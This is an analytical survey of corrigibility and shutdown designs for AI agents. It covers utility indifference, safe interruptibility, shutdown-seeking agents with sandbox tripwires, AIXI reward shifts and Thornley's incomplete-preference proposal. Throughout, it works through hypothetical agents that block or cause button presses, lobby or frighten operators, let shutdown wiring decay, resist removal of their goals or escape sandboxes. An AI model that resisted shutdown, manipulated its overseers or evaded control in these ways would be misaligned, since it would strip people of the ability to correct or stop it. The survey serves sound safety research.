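Armstrong claims that people who can access u and change or check it can make the AI indifferent without understanding u any further. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, say the same about this family of methods. The claim is right if u is a formula too long to understand, since a programmer can add a term to it without knowing what the rest does. It is much less clear what to do when there is no formula and people have to infer u from what the agent does.

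The same route is best under R and R′, the two reward functions from the previous section, if nobody stops the agent. Finishing is worth 10 under both, but an interrupted run is worth 0 under R and 6 under R′. To make an interrupted run worth as much as finishing, we must add 10 to its reward under R and 4 under R′. Suppose people press the button with probability 0.9 if the agent allows it and 0.1 if the agent tries to block them, and that blocking reduces the agent's reward by 1.

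| Agent's function | Correction | Value of a stop | Allow | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| R′ | none | 6 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| R′ | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| R′ | 10 | 16 | 15.4 | 9.6 |

Each agent lets people press the button if its correction is right. With a correction of 4, the agent with R blocks the press. With a correction of 10, the agent with R′ allows it, but only because it now prefers to be stopped. It would give up as much as 0.6 units of utility to turn a 90% chance of a press into a certainty, and as much as 3 if the chance were only 50%. A correction of 7, midway between the two, works for neither agent. A stop is then worth 7 to the agent with R, which still blocks the press, and 13 to the agent with R′, which still prefers to be stopped.

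Every utility function of this kind has a correction that works, but no single correction works for all of them. Observing how the agent responds to being stopped might show which correction it needs, but if both functions are admissible given all the facts, no value for the correction is uniquely right.

The correction also depends on what the agent believes, because U(E₁) and U(E₀) are averages weighted by its own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that where the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, programmers must calculate the correction from the agent's model. For example, suppose the agent with R is sure that it will finish, but an engineer thinks it has only an even chance and so adds 5. The agent will still block the button.

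### Letting the agent calculate its own correction

Perhaps nobody needs to choose a number. Armstrong's correction is a procedure that turns any u into the matching v, so one could build it into the agent and apply it to whatever utility function the agent has. It would produce 10 for R and 4 for R′, and the agent would allow the press in either case.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how useful this is with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to show they want no more petrol cars, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay. Holtman tried to prevent this by changing the reward for electric cars after the press.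 The agent still lobbied for delay at 1.5, lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5, and stopped lobbying only at exactly 2. People would have to program in that exact value before the agent started, because if they waited until the press to choose it, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with seeing that the agent can calculate the value itself when someone presses the button.

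This solves the problem for people who don't know the agent's utility function, provided that the agent runs the procedure on the same function it acts on. It's less obvious that it helps if no fact determines u. The procedure may work on every admissible function, but to subtract the value of a stop, a program has to read a particular number from somewhere in the system. If nothing makes R rather than R′ the agent's function, then no fact determines whether that number should be 0 or 6.

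Engineers can avoid this difficulty by building the agent so that it chooses by adding up certain stored numbers. Those are then the numbers to correct, even if a philosopher would say that the agent "really" wants something else. But the engineers have then given the agent a utility function in the component sense, rather than corrected a goal it already had.

Adding the procedure to a finished network is much riskier, because the numbers it uses may not determine the network's choices. For example, correcting the estimates of the CoinRun agent's critic after training would not have changed the agent's moves, because only the actor chose them. Engineers could instead give the compensation as a reward during training, but as with any reward, the network might score well without coming to value stops as intended.

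Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, accepted a limit of this kind in a comment on Soares's post *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014). He said that everything the group had written so far relied on being able to specify the utility function in detail. He saw this work as a precaution to take while building an AI, one that couldn't be added to a finished system of another kind.

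### A second utility function for shutdown

Blowing up an agent requires nothing of it, but shutting down safely may take some work, such as bringing machinery to a halt. Soares and colleagues therefore use two functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutdown. In their model the agent takes a first action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

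f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term is a bonus that makes up for the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f depends only on the first action, it cannot affect which final action is best, so after a press the agent chooses the final action that maximizes U_S.

Before any press, the agent's expected utility is calculated as in Armstrong's proof. If somebody presses the button, the U_S terms cancel on average, leaving E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If nobody does, the expected utility is the same. The first action therefore has this value however likely a press is, so the agent will not give up any U_N to change that probability.

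This also solves the problem of choosing numbers for U_S, since multiplying U_S by a thousand or adding a million to it doesn't change the agent's choices in this model. But the numbers stop mattering only because U_S no longer influences the first action. Three of the design's faults come from that lack of influence or from the way f compensates the agent.

The agent acts as if nobody will press the button, even when it is almost certain that somebody will. It would accept a bet that wins one unit of U_N if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does.

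The agent also has a reason to "manage the news", a phrase Soares and colleagues borrow from David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If the coin then lands tails, the agent shuts down and gets a bonus based on the value of heads.

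An agent in this position would also remove an arm that pressed the button if the coin landed heads. Neither arm does any harm, but an agent that couldn't reach its button might do harm after every disappointment to make people press it. The ban on causing a press was meant to prevent such harm.

Giving a button press a fixed weight does not solve the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an agent that gives a weight of 0.25 to worlds where the button is pressed and 0.75 to worlds where it isn't, regardless of what the agent believes. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It now calculates the chance of a collision as only 25%.

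### Repairs for managing the news

The problem in the coin example is that the agent receives the same bonus whether the coin lands heads or tails. Armstrong's 2010 construction compares only worlds with the same history, so if the coin lands before X, an agent stopped after tails is compensated for tails. A commenter called Karl proposed much the same thing for the two-function version in the comments on So8res's post. The agent's bonus would then depend on what it has observed, and building the arm would be worth 5, no more than watching.

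Soares preferred a related version that uses causal interventions. The agent considers what would happen if the button's state were set directly, without changing anything that normally leads to a press. Armstrong replied that such an agent is open to a kind of blackmail. Suppose somebody asks it for 1 unit of utility and promises to give it 2 if its record of the button reads "not pressed". People are about to press the button, so the agent will get nothing back. But it evaluates the deal by supposing that the record reads "not pressed" whatever people do, so it expects a net gain of 1 and accepts. Soares agreed that this was a flaw in his version.

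Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest replacing the event with one that the agent can't influence. They describe a robot that checks people's ages at the door of a concert, gives wristbands to the adults, and later earns a reward for selling drinks to anyone with a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. They fix this by basing the drinks reward on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change that, so it goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. This method works badly for an off switch, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise. People want the agent to respond to whether they press the button, not to whether they would have pressed it if the agent had behaved differently. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another method, based on events that the agent can't influence or distinguish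 from the real one.

### Why the agent lets its button decay

Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop when the button is pressed lowers U_N by one unit, and that machinery that keeps running after a press is disastrous under U_S.

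| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 100 | 1,101 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 101 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The disaster lowers U_S by 1,000 units, but the correction rises by 1,001, which offsets this loss and adds the one unit of U_N that the agent saved. It would make the same choice if the disaster were a million times worse. Soares and colleagues think this will be harder to repair than managing the news, because this kind of compensation is central to the method.

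Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of a utility function. It discusses a variant in which the offset is the agent's maximum expected utility under U_N minus its maximum expected utility under U_S. When the agent makes a series of choices, one of two problems arises. If it evaluates the future using its current offset, it will disapprove of its later self for using a new one. If its utility function takes the later offsets into account, anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the offset, and the agent acts as if U_N were its whole utility function. If it can rewrite itself, it won't keep its shutdown function.

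Arbital attributes this formula to Armstrong's 2010 report, but the report has only one utility function. Its formula does subtract U(E₁), and it makes the AI just as indifferent to what happens when X = 1. Armstrong wanted this indifference because it keeps the AI away from the explosives, but it also means the AI would make no effort to repair a broken detonator.

### Holtman's agent and its reward function

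Holtman thinks that Soares and colleagues reached their result about the shutdown button partly because of how they modelled the agent. Their utility function is "Platonic", meaning that it lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman stores the reward function inside the simulated world. At each step the agent maximises whatever function it finds there, and it judges any change to that function by its current one. It will usually avoid creating a successor with a materially different function, because the successor's actions would score worse by the current function. As long as somebody might press the button, the agent also protects the part of the function that governs its behaviour after a press.

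With the correction in place, the agent in the car factory builds petrol cars until people press the button and electric cars afterwards. It never lobbies, however much influence Holtman gives it. He had to add further terms as he made the simulated world more complex, but he claims that the final design meets all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set.

Holtman's simulations show how fragile this can be. In one, a magical cat offers the agent some free petrol cars if it will delete its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies to delay the button press. With a large penalty for changing its reward function, the agent holds out until the offer reaches about five thousand cars. But Holtman warns that too large a penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or to give in to anybody who threatened to alter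 its function.

In another simulation, pressing or disabling the button changes how many cars the agent builds in that step. The agent leaves the button alone if interfering would lose it 1% of the cars, but interferes if it would gain 1%, with no preference between pressing and disabling. The correction makes the agent indifferent to what the button does, so even a small effect on its task determines whether it interferes. Soares and colleagues had noticed this too. For example, an agent that needs the copper in its shutdown wiring would presumably take it.

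Holtman's agent also depends entirely on its reward function. He can correct it because he wrote both functions, knows where the agent stores them and built the agent to maximise them. Nobody knows how to find such a store, if one exists, in a network whose goals emerged in training.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include Holtman's design among the indifference methods. They conclude that no existing algorithm meets all the criteria in the informal definition of corrigibility, which also forbids the agent to manipulate or deceive people. They prove that utility indifference gives good results if four conditions hold. First, pursuing the normal task must leave the human "vigilant", meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. Second, pursuing the task must leave the agent able to obey. Third, both instructions must be possible whatever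 the agent does. Fourth, shutting down must not itself do harm. The method guarantees none of these conditions. The first two depend on the task, and the first is very close to what the method was supposed to achieve.

They give an example in which a human is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. She asks for what she wants if the agent leaves her alone, but if it manipulates her, she may not ask for shutdown when she needs it. Whenever manipulation earns the indifferent agent any extra reward, it manipulates her and then obeys whatever she says. On average, she is worse off than if it had simply shut down. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses interventions to make an agent prepare for shutdown and avoid building helpers that ignore the button, but it fails in this example in the same way.

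Carey and Everitt define good shutdown behaviour by what the agent does and the results. They point out that this makes their standard easier to test, because one needn't look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility. Utility indifference, by contrast, is a method for producing the behaviour, and it needs a utility function to correct.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask whether interruptions during training will teach an agent to avoid or seek them, without attributing a utility function to the finished agent. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut down the robot and bring it indoors, which earns it nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has less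 reason to go outside, even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions with those of a fixed policy, such as stopping all movement. The override is part of the agent's design, so the agent doesn't choose whether to obey. The remaining problem is to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if training leads it to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

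Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state. After every step, they update the estimate for the last action using the reward it earned and the value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces the agent to do something useless, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led there, while Q-learning updates its estimate as if the agent had been free to take the best action.

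Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a two-state world, where each step into the future halves the value of a reward. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to the second and earn 1 at every step, worth 2. But operators sometimes interrupt it in the second state and force an action that earns nothing. If they do this at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa needs only a small repair, which is to update its estimates with an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator forced.

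This approach requires a reward signal, which Orseau and Armstrong assume is correct for the task, but it doesn't require anyone to specify what the trained agent wants. For example, R and R′ have the same best policy when nobody interferes. A safely interruptible agent learns that policy in the long run, whichever of the two its trainers use. The 6-unit difference between them after a stop would make a fixed correction fail, but it doesn't change the policy this agent eventually learns.

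The guarantee is fairly narrow, though. For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions cannot always succeed during training, because the agent would then never explore some of its options. The probability that an interruption succeeds approaches certainty only in the limit, and the result also holds only in the limit, so it puts no bound on what the agent does in its first year. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this way. This gap is significant because the usual methods for training language models by reinforcement learning belong to this family.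 A neural network also cannot encounter every possible situation in training, so the theorem does not establish how it will treat a switch unlike any it was trained with.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent learns the best policy for a world without interruptions, and that policy may include breaking the switch if that helps with the task. Arbital's deeper criticism is that the result depends on the agent being unable to foresee an interruption, because a Q-learning agent always assumes that it will take the best action next. A more capable agent that understood what its operators were doing could read about the button in a manual and plan to avoid it before anyone pressed it.

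## Agents whose only final goal is to be shut down

An agent that learns about its off switch is less worrying if it wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call their approach "beneficial goal misalignment". The agent's final goal, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is to be shut down. People don't share that goal, but they benefit from the work the agent has to do to achieve it.

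Suppose developers fear that an agent will learn to hack. They put its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe once the agent has completed some tasks. An agent that can't break the code has to do the tasks. If it learns to break the code, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so it never uses its new skill on anybody. Developers worried about internet access can post the shutdown procedure on a website, and those worried that a robot will escape from a locked room can put the button just outside the door.

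To give an agent this goal, Goldstein and Robinson suggest placing a shutdown button in its training environment and rewarding it heavily whenever it presses the button. They say this could work in reinforcement learning, and they think it would be considerably harder to produce the precise balance between two goals that utility indifference needs. The same goal also suits any job, because each user can hold a shutdown command and offer it in return for whatever work they need.

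Goldstein and Robinson also expect such an agent to have fewer dangerous instrumental goals. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and be 99.999% sure it has succeeded, yet still have a reason to make more or to count them again. They call this entrenchment, and it could go on until the agent competes with people for resources. An agent that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it has succeeded. It is also hard for an agent to believe falsely that it has shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists.

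The remaining benefit of these agents is that one that learned to hack would switch itself off, and this tripwire means developers who release the agent need not watch constantly for signs of hacking. Goldstein and Robinson admit that this doesn't help with an agent that secretly has some other goal and behaves well in tests so that people will release it.

Several proposals describe agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* and Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) both name the idea after a cartoon creature that exists to do one task and vanishes when it is done. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops the idea in more detail, using two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the rest of the world. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is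 deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should make it easy to escape the inner sandbox. For example, the agent might get out by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided that the puzzles are easier than manipulating the people outside. An agent that can't get out pursues a secondary goal of being helpful.

### Shutdown by midnight

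An agent whose only final goal is to be shut down fails Thornley's standard because it tries to get its shutdown button pressed. It also isn't neutral about timing, and will give something up to be shut down sooner. Goldstein and Robinson accept this because they think wanting to be shut down is safe enough.

In return, the design demands very little of the agent's preferences. Nobody has to write a utility function or add a correction to one. Suppose that the agent cares only about whether it shuts down by midnight, and that its utility is a if it does and b if it doesn't. An option that leads to shutdown by midnight with probability p has an expected utility of

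b + p(a − b).

If an agent assigns a higher utility to being shut down than to not being shut down, it always prefers a higher probability of shutdown. An agent with utilities of 1 and 0 makes the same choices as one with utilities of 1,000 and 999. With only two outcomes, all the utility functions that rank shutdown higher are rescalings of one another, so it doesn't matter which of them is the agent's, or whether any fact settles this. The agent doesn't need a utility function at all. It only needs to prefer shutdown and satisfy Better Chances, the condition that an agent prefers a higher probability of whichever outcome it prefers.

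This is a great improvement on utility indifference, where a correction of 10 worked for R and failed for R′. But the example depends on the deadline. Every trajectory ends in shutdown, so an agent that wanted only to be shut down eventually would succeed whatever it did. The goal therefore has to include timing, and an agent that prefers an earlier shutdown to a later one faces more than two outcomes.

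Suppose people offer to shut an agent down in a month, once it has finished a job. It could instead try to crack the safe, with a 60% chance of being shut down tonight, but if it fails they will withdraw the offer and keep it running indefinitely. If shutdown tonight is worth 1 and no shutdown is worth 0, trying the safe has an expected value of 0.6. An agent that values shutdown in a month at 0.9 will therefore do the job, while one that values it at 0.4 will try the safe. Both agents rank the outcomes in the same order, so people can't predict from the ranking alone whether they will get any work.

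The tripwire is less sensitive to these numbers. An agent that is certain it can crack the safe tonight will do so as long as it values shutdown in a month at less than 1. But few plans are certain to work. Suppose an attempt tonight would succeed with probability 0.99, while a year of preparation, in which the agent took over the power supply and locked out everyone who might interfere, would raise this to 0.9999. The agent prepares if it values shutdown in a year at more than about 0.9901. If it cares only about being shut down by a deadline more than a year away, it always prepares. Strength of preference then stops mattering, but the agent would do anything for a slightly better chance of being shut down by the deadline.

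Conitzer has the same worry, that an agent able to shut down might delay doing so to make major changes to the world that favour its plan. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might stop an agent that tried to disempower them first, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown is more reliable. People who noticed what the agent was doing could also let it shut down at once. This seems right for an agent that its operators could still defeat, but a much more capable one might expect its preparations to succeed.

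If the agent can shut down more than once, more of its utilities matter. Goldstein and Robinson mention that training might accidentally produce an agent that wants as many shutdowns as possible, and so needs somebody to keep turning it back on. Whether it would choose one certain shutdown or an even chance of three or none depends on more than how it ranks those outcomes. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may first set up defences against anyone who might disable it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think an agent that wants a permanent shutdown would have less reason to set up defences, though it might still want to prevent anyone from restarting it.

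Conitzer's secondary goal also needs a set rate for trading it off against shutdown. The agent might keep trying to escape the inner sandbox and do no useful work. Conitzer thinks developers could arrange things so that, after a short while, the agent does best to give up and get on with its task. But if shutdown has absolute priority, the agent should give up only when further attempts add nothing to its chances of shutdown. If shutdown doesn't have absolute priority, somebody has to decide how much helpfulness a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth. Likewise, if the agent dislikes effort, somebody has to decide how much effort that chance is worth.

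### What the goal is about

Where strength of preference doesn't matter, the proposal depends on the agent having shutdown as its only final goal. Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to define than the goals people usually want an agent to have. Developers will have many reasons to let agents monitor their own use of computing power, so they could define shutdown as that use falling below some threshold.

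Shutdown, defined as computing use below some threshold, is plainly easier to specify than human flourishing, because it involves no controversial judgement about value and an engineer can measure it. Other simple goals, such as making a thousand paperclips, are about as easy to define, so the main attraction of shutdown is that an agent stops acting once it reaches that state. That holds only if meeting the definition really does stop the agent. A program could keep its own computing use below the threshold while another program carried on its work, and this is only one of the ways in which readings of "shutdown" can differ.

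Defining a goal is also easier than instilling it. In training, pressing the button, shutting down and earning the reward would all happen together, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did in CoinRun. Goldstein and Robinson recognise that an agent might come to care about pressing the button itself, and then disable the button so that pressing it wouldn't cause a shutdown. An agent that cared only about shutting down could also be dangerous, since it might blow up the world to do so. Conitzer therefore suggests that the goal should be to shut down by pressing the button. This describes the intended goal better, but training may still fail to instil it.

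*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another way such an agent can fail. If people want an agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown are valuable as means. An agent that confuses this value with reward counts each step as rewarding, and may stay on to keep taking steps.

Developers could instead state the goal in English to a language model. Conitzer points out that the instruction would compete with what the model had already learned. A model trained to complete all its objectives might delay shutting down until it had achieved the secondary one as well as possible, even if it was told to shut down quickly.

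None of these failures depends on the scale of a utility function. If one admissible function assigns value to being shut down and another to pressing the button, the tripwire works under the first but may fail under the second. Developers might separate the two by training the agent with dummy buttons as well as real ones, but they can't include every case. Mistakes may also be hard to correct later. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. An agent that had learned to value pressing the button would have a similar reason to resist.

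### When a shift in rewards changes the goal

Goldstein and Robinson suggest fixing an agent that cares about the button by building the wish for shutdown deeper into reinforcement learning, making all the agent's rewards negative. The idea comes from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a study of AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. The probabilities AIXI gives to what it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions.

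Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although nobody wrote this zero into the agent. They then consider a version that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

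The table shows how this happens for an agent that can run for up to ten steps. The agent starts with a reward of 1 for each step, and then its designers subtract 2 from every reward.

| Life | Reward of 1 per step | Reward of −1 per step, death worth 0 | Reward of −1 per step, death worth −2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Stop after four steps | 4 | −4 | −16 |
| Run for ten steps | 10 | −10 | −10 |

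With a reward of 1 per step the agent does best to keep running, and with a reward of −1 it does best to stop at once. Adding a constant to a utility function is harmless when it adds the same number to the value of every complete life. Here the designers subtract 2 from each step, which takes 8 from a life of four steps and 20 from a life of ten, so the agent has a different utility function over trajectories and different preferences. In the right-hand column, they subtract 2 from the steps after death as well. Every life then loses 20, and the agent goes back to preferring the longest. People normally regard the shift as harmless because in an ordinary model with an explicit state for death it would cover that state too, whereas in AIXI death stays at zero when the other rewards change.

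AIXI's missing probability may not stand for death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, because some of the hypotheses the agent considers stop making predictions. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. If we interpret it as death, we have to assign utilities to histories that stop partway, and zero is only one choice. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step it survives with an even chance of dying at each step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1. If death is worth zero, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. But if each step from death onward counted as 1, the risky policy would be worth 4/3.

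Ordinary trained agents show the same effect of a fixed zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, reports that many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. Depending on the sign of the rewards they learn, this biases agents towards ending episodes early or prolonging them. In one pair of tests, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. The reward per step is 1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm that learns negative rewards everywhere will do well in the second test even if it has learned nothing else about the task.

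*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive and negative rewards in small simulated worlds. Agents trained with positive rewards never learned the task and always ran until the time limit. In a world with several ways to end an episode, agents trained with negative rewards finished sooner than those trained with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. Learning to end episodes in a game is not the same as wanting to be shut down, but the experiments show that the sign of the reward can affect how long a trained agent keeps going, whether or not its designers intended this.

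Martin and colleagues proposed negative rewards as a tripwire years before Goldstein and Robinson's work. Nobody would have to specify which abilities are dangerous, because the agent would destroy itself as soon as it was able to. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. Such an agent would also do little work if its switch were within reach, which is why Goldstein and Robinson need their barriers. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent like this as fairly safe but not very useful.

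### Harming people to get shut down

Soares and colleagues rejected agents of this kind as manipulative. Suppose that a long job gives an agent a 95% chance of shutdown and frightening its operators gives it a 99% chance. If shutdown is all it wants, it will frighten them, because its utility function gives no weight to harming people. An agent that wanted staples would have some reason not to threaten anyone, because people might respond by switching it off, but a shutdown-seeking agent wants that response. Its incentive to threaten people grows with the difficulty of the job, and Slime Mold Time Mold also sees trouble in tasks that are too hard to finish.

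Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the environment. If an agent that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to make people turn it off, they can turn it off and build a version that gains less from misbehaving. For example, they could threaten the new version with a "slow shutdown", cutting its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but not turning it off completely. Goldstein and Robinson think a decisive objection would have to show that effective barriers are impossible.

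This reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures but much less reassuring for an act that people can't undo, because they would find out that the barriers were wrong only after the harm. Slow shutdown also deters an agent only if it minds waiting, and how much it minds is one of the quantities that seemed irrelevant in the two-outcome case. It seems odd to ask critics to prove that no barriers could work, when developers would be relying on the ones they had built.

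Developers could also use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods, and then release agents with other goals. Goldstein and Robinson suggest this to avoid the loss of usefulness, but they acknowledge that the released agents would have no tripwire.

### Selection and helpers

Conitzer lists the assumptions needed to prove that the tripwire works. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an agent with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger. That agent must break out and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger agents. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and worries that after each shutdown people would just reinforce the inner sandbox and try again.

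Selection could make this worse. An agent that keeps switching itself off earns its developers nothing, so they have a reason to keep the versions that continue working. Some of these will continue because they can't reach the button, and others because training never gave them the goal. Their ordinary behaviour may not show which reason applies. Users who find the goal inconvenient will try to remove it. Among copies and modified versions, those that lack the goal will tend to keep running while the rest disappear, even if nobody intends this. Goldstein and Robinson don't claim to prevent every such loss, and they list an agent's spontaneous change of desires among the problems their proposal doesn't address.

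If an agent keeps its goal for years, people might come to depend on it, and it might then find a way to shut down. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an agent solves either straight away or never. AIXI behaves a little like this. Martin and colleagues show that because AIXI never observes its own death, each danger it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe. A similar agent that wanted to die would presumably lose confidence in a method that had repeatedly failed.

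The agent may also create helpers that outlive it. Suppose people promise to shut it down once it has produced enough paperclips. It may build other agents to do parts of the work, and these may not want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent, like its makers, would worry that a helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously. They argue that since a shutdown goal is a general way of making agents safe, the agent might well give its helpers one.

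The two positions seem to differ in an important way, however, because people have to live with what they build, whereas this agent has no final goal that concerns anything after its shutdown. It has a reason to avoid building a helper that would keep it running, but no reason to care what a helper does after it shuts down. Conitzer notes that the agent might stay on to help similar agents shut down, if it took its own helpfulness as evidence that they would do the same for it. It might also release powerful new systems to make sure its shutdown had succeeded. A system whose job was to keep another one off would have the usual reason to stop people from switching it off.

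## Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

An agent that cares how long it runs may interfere with its off switch, either to avoid shutdown or to cause it. Thornley proposes training agents that don't care how long they run. Such an agent could prefer a productive week to a wasted week and a productive year to a wasted year, but it would have no preference between any week and any year. Its preferences must be incomplete, because an agent with complete preferences can't disregard how long it runs in this way and still be very useful.

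### Why complete preferences are a problem

Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts has three possible trajectories. In Long 5, it runs for a long time and discovers five facts. In Long 4, it runs for just as long and discovers four. In Short, people shut it down early. To be useful, the agent should prefer Long 5 to Long 4. If its preferences are also complete and transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, it must have a preference between Short and at least one of the long trajectories.

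To see why, suppose the agent lacks a preference between Short and Long 4. Because its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them. It prefers Long 5 to Long 4, so it also prefers Long 5 to Short. If it instead lacks a preference between Short and Long 5, it must be indifferent between those two, so it prefers Short to Long 4. Either way, it has a preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

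A useful agent will have many such preferences. In Thornley's version of the example, the agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the lengths are the same. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent can lack a preference between the two trajectories in at most six of them. In each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to make a button press either less likely or more likely.

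Thornley also proves that an agent with complete preferences will sometimes accept a loss to change when it shuts down, provided it is patient enough to give up a little now for more later. Suppose it would give up one of today's facts to discover three more tomorrow. If it likes five facts today and five tomorrow at least as much as five today and shutdown tonight, then it prefers four today and eight tomorrow to five today and shutdown. Suppose instead that it prefers the shutdown, and that it wouldn't give up three facts tomorrow for one extra today. Then it prefers five today and shutdown to six today and two tomorrow. So it will give up a fact today to keep running in the first case, and to shut down in the second. The theorem doesn't show that blocking a button ever offers such a trade, but it suggests that developers can't rely on losses to deter the agent from interfering with the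 button.

A safe and useful agent therefore has to violate one of the assumptions. According to Thornley, agents with utility indifference violate the one about other options, because their correction varies with the situation. Thornley instead proposes agents that violate completeness.

### POST and what counts as a preference

POST requires an agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and to lack a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths. Without the first requirement, an agent that did everything at random would satisfy POST.

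On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose stochastically. An indifferent agent stops choosing stochastically as soon as we improve or worsen one of the options, while an agent with a preferential gap keeps doing so after at least some of these changes.

If the fact-discovering agent satisfies POST, it sometimes picks Short over Long 4 and sometimes the reverse. Its choice still varies when we replace Long 4 with Long 5, even though it would always pick Long 5 over Long 4. The theorem rules out this pattern for complete preferences.

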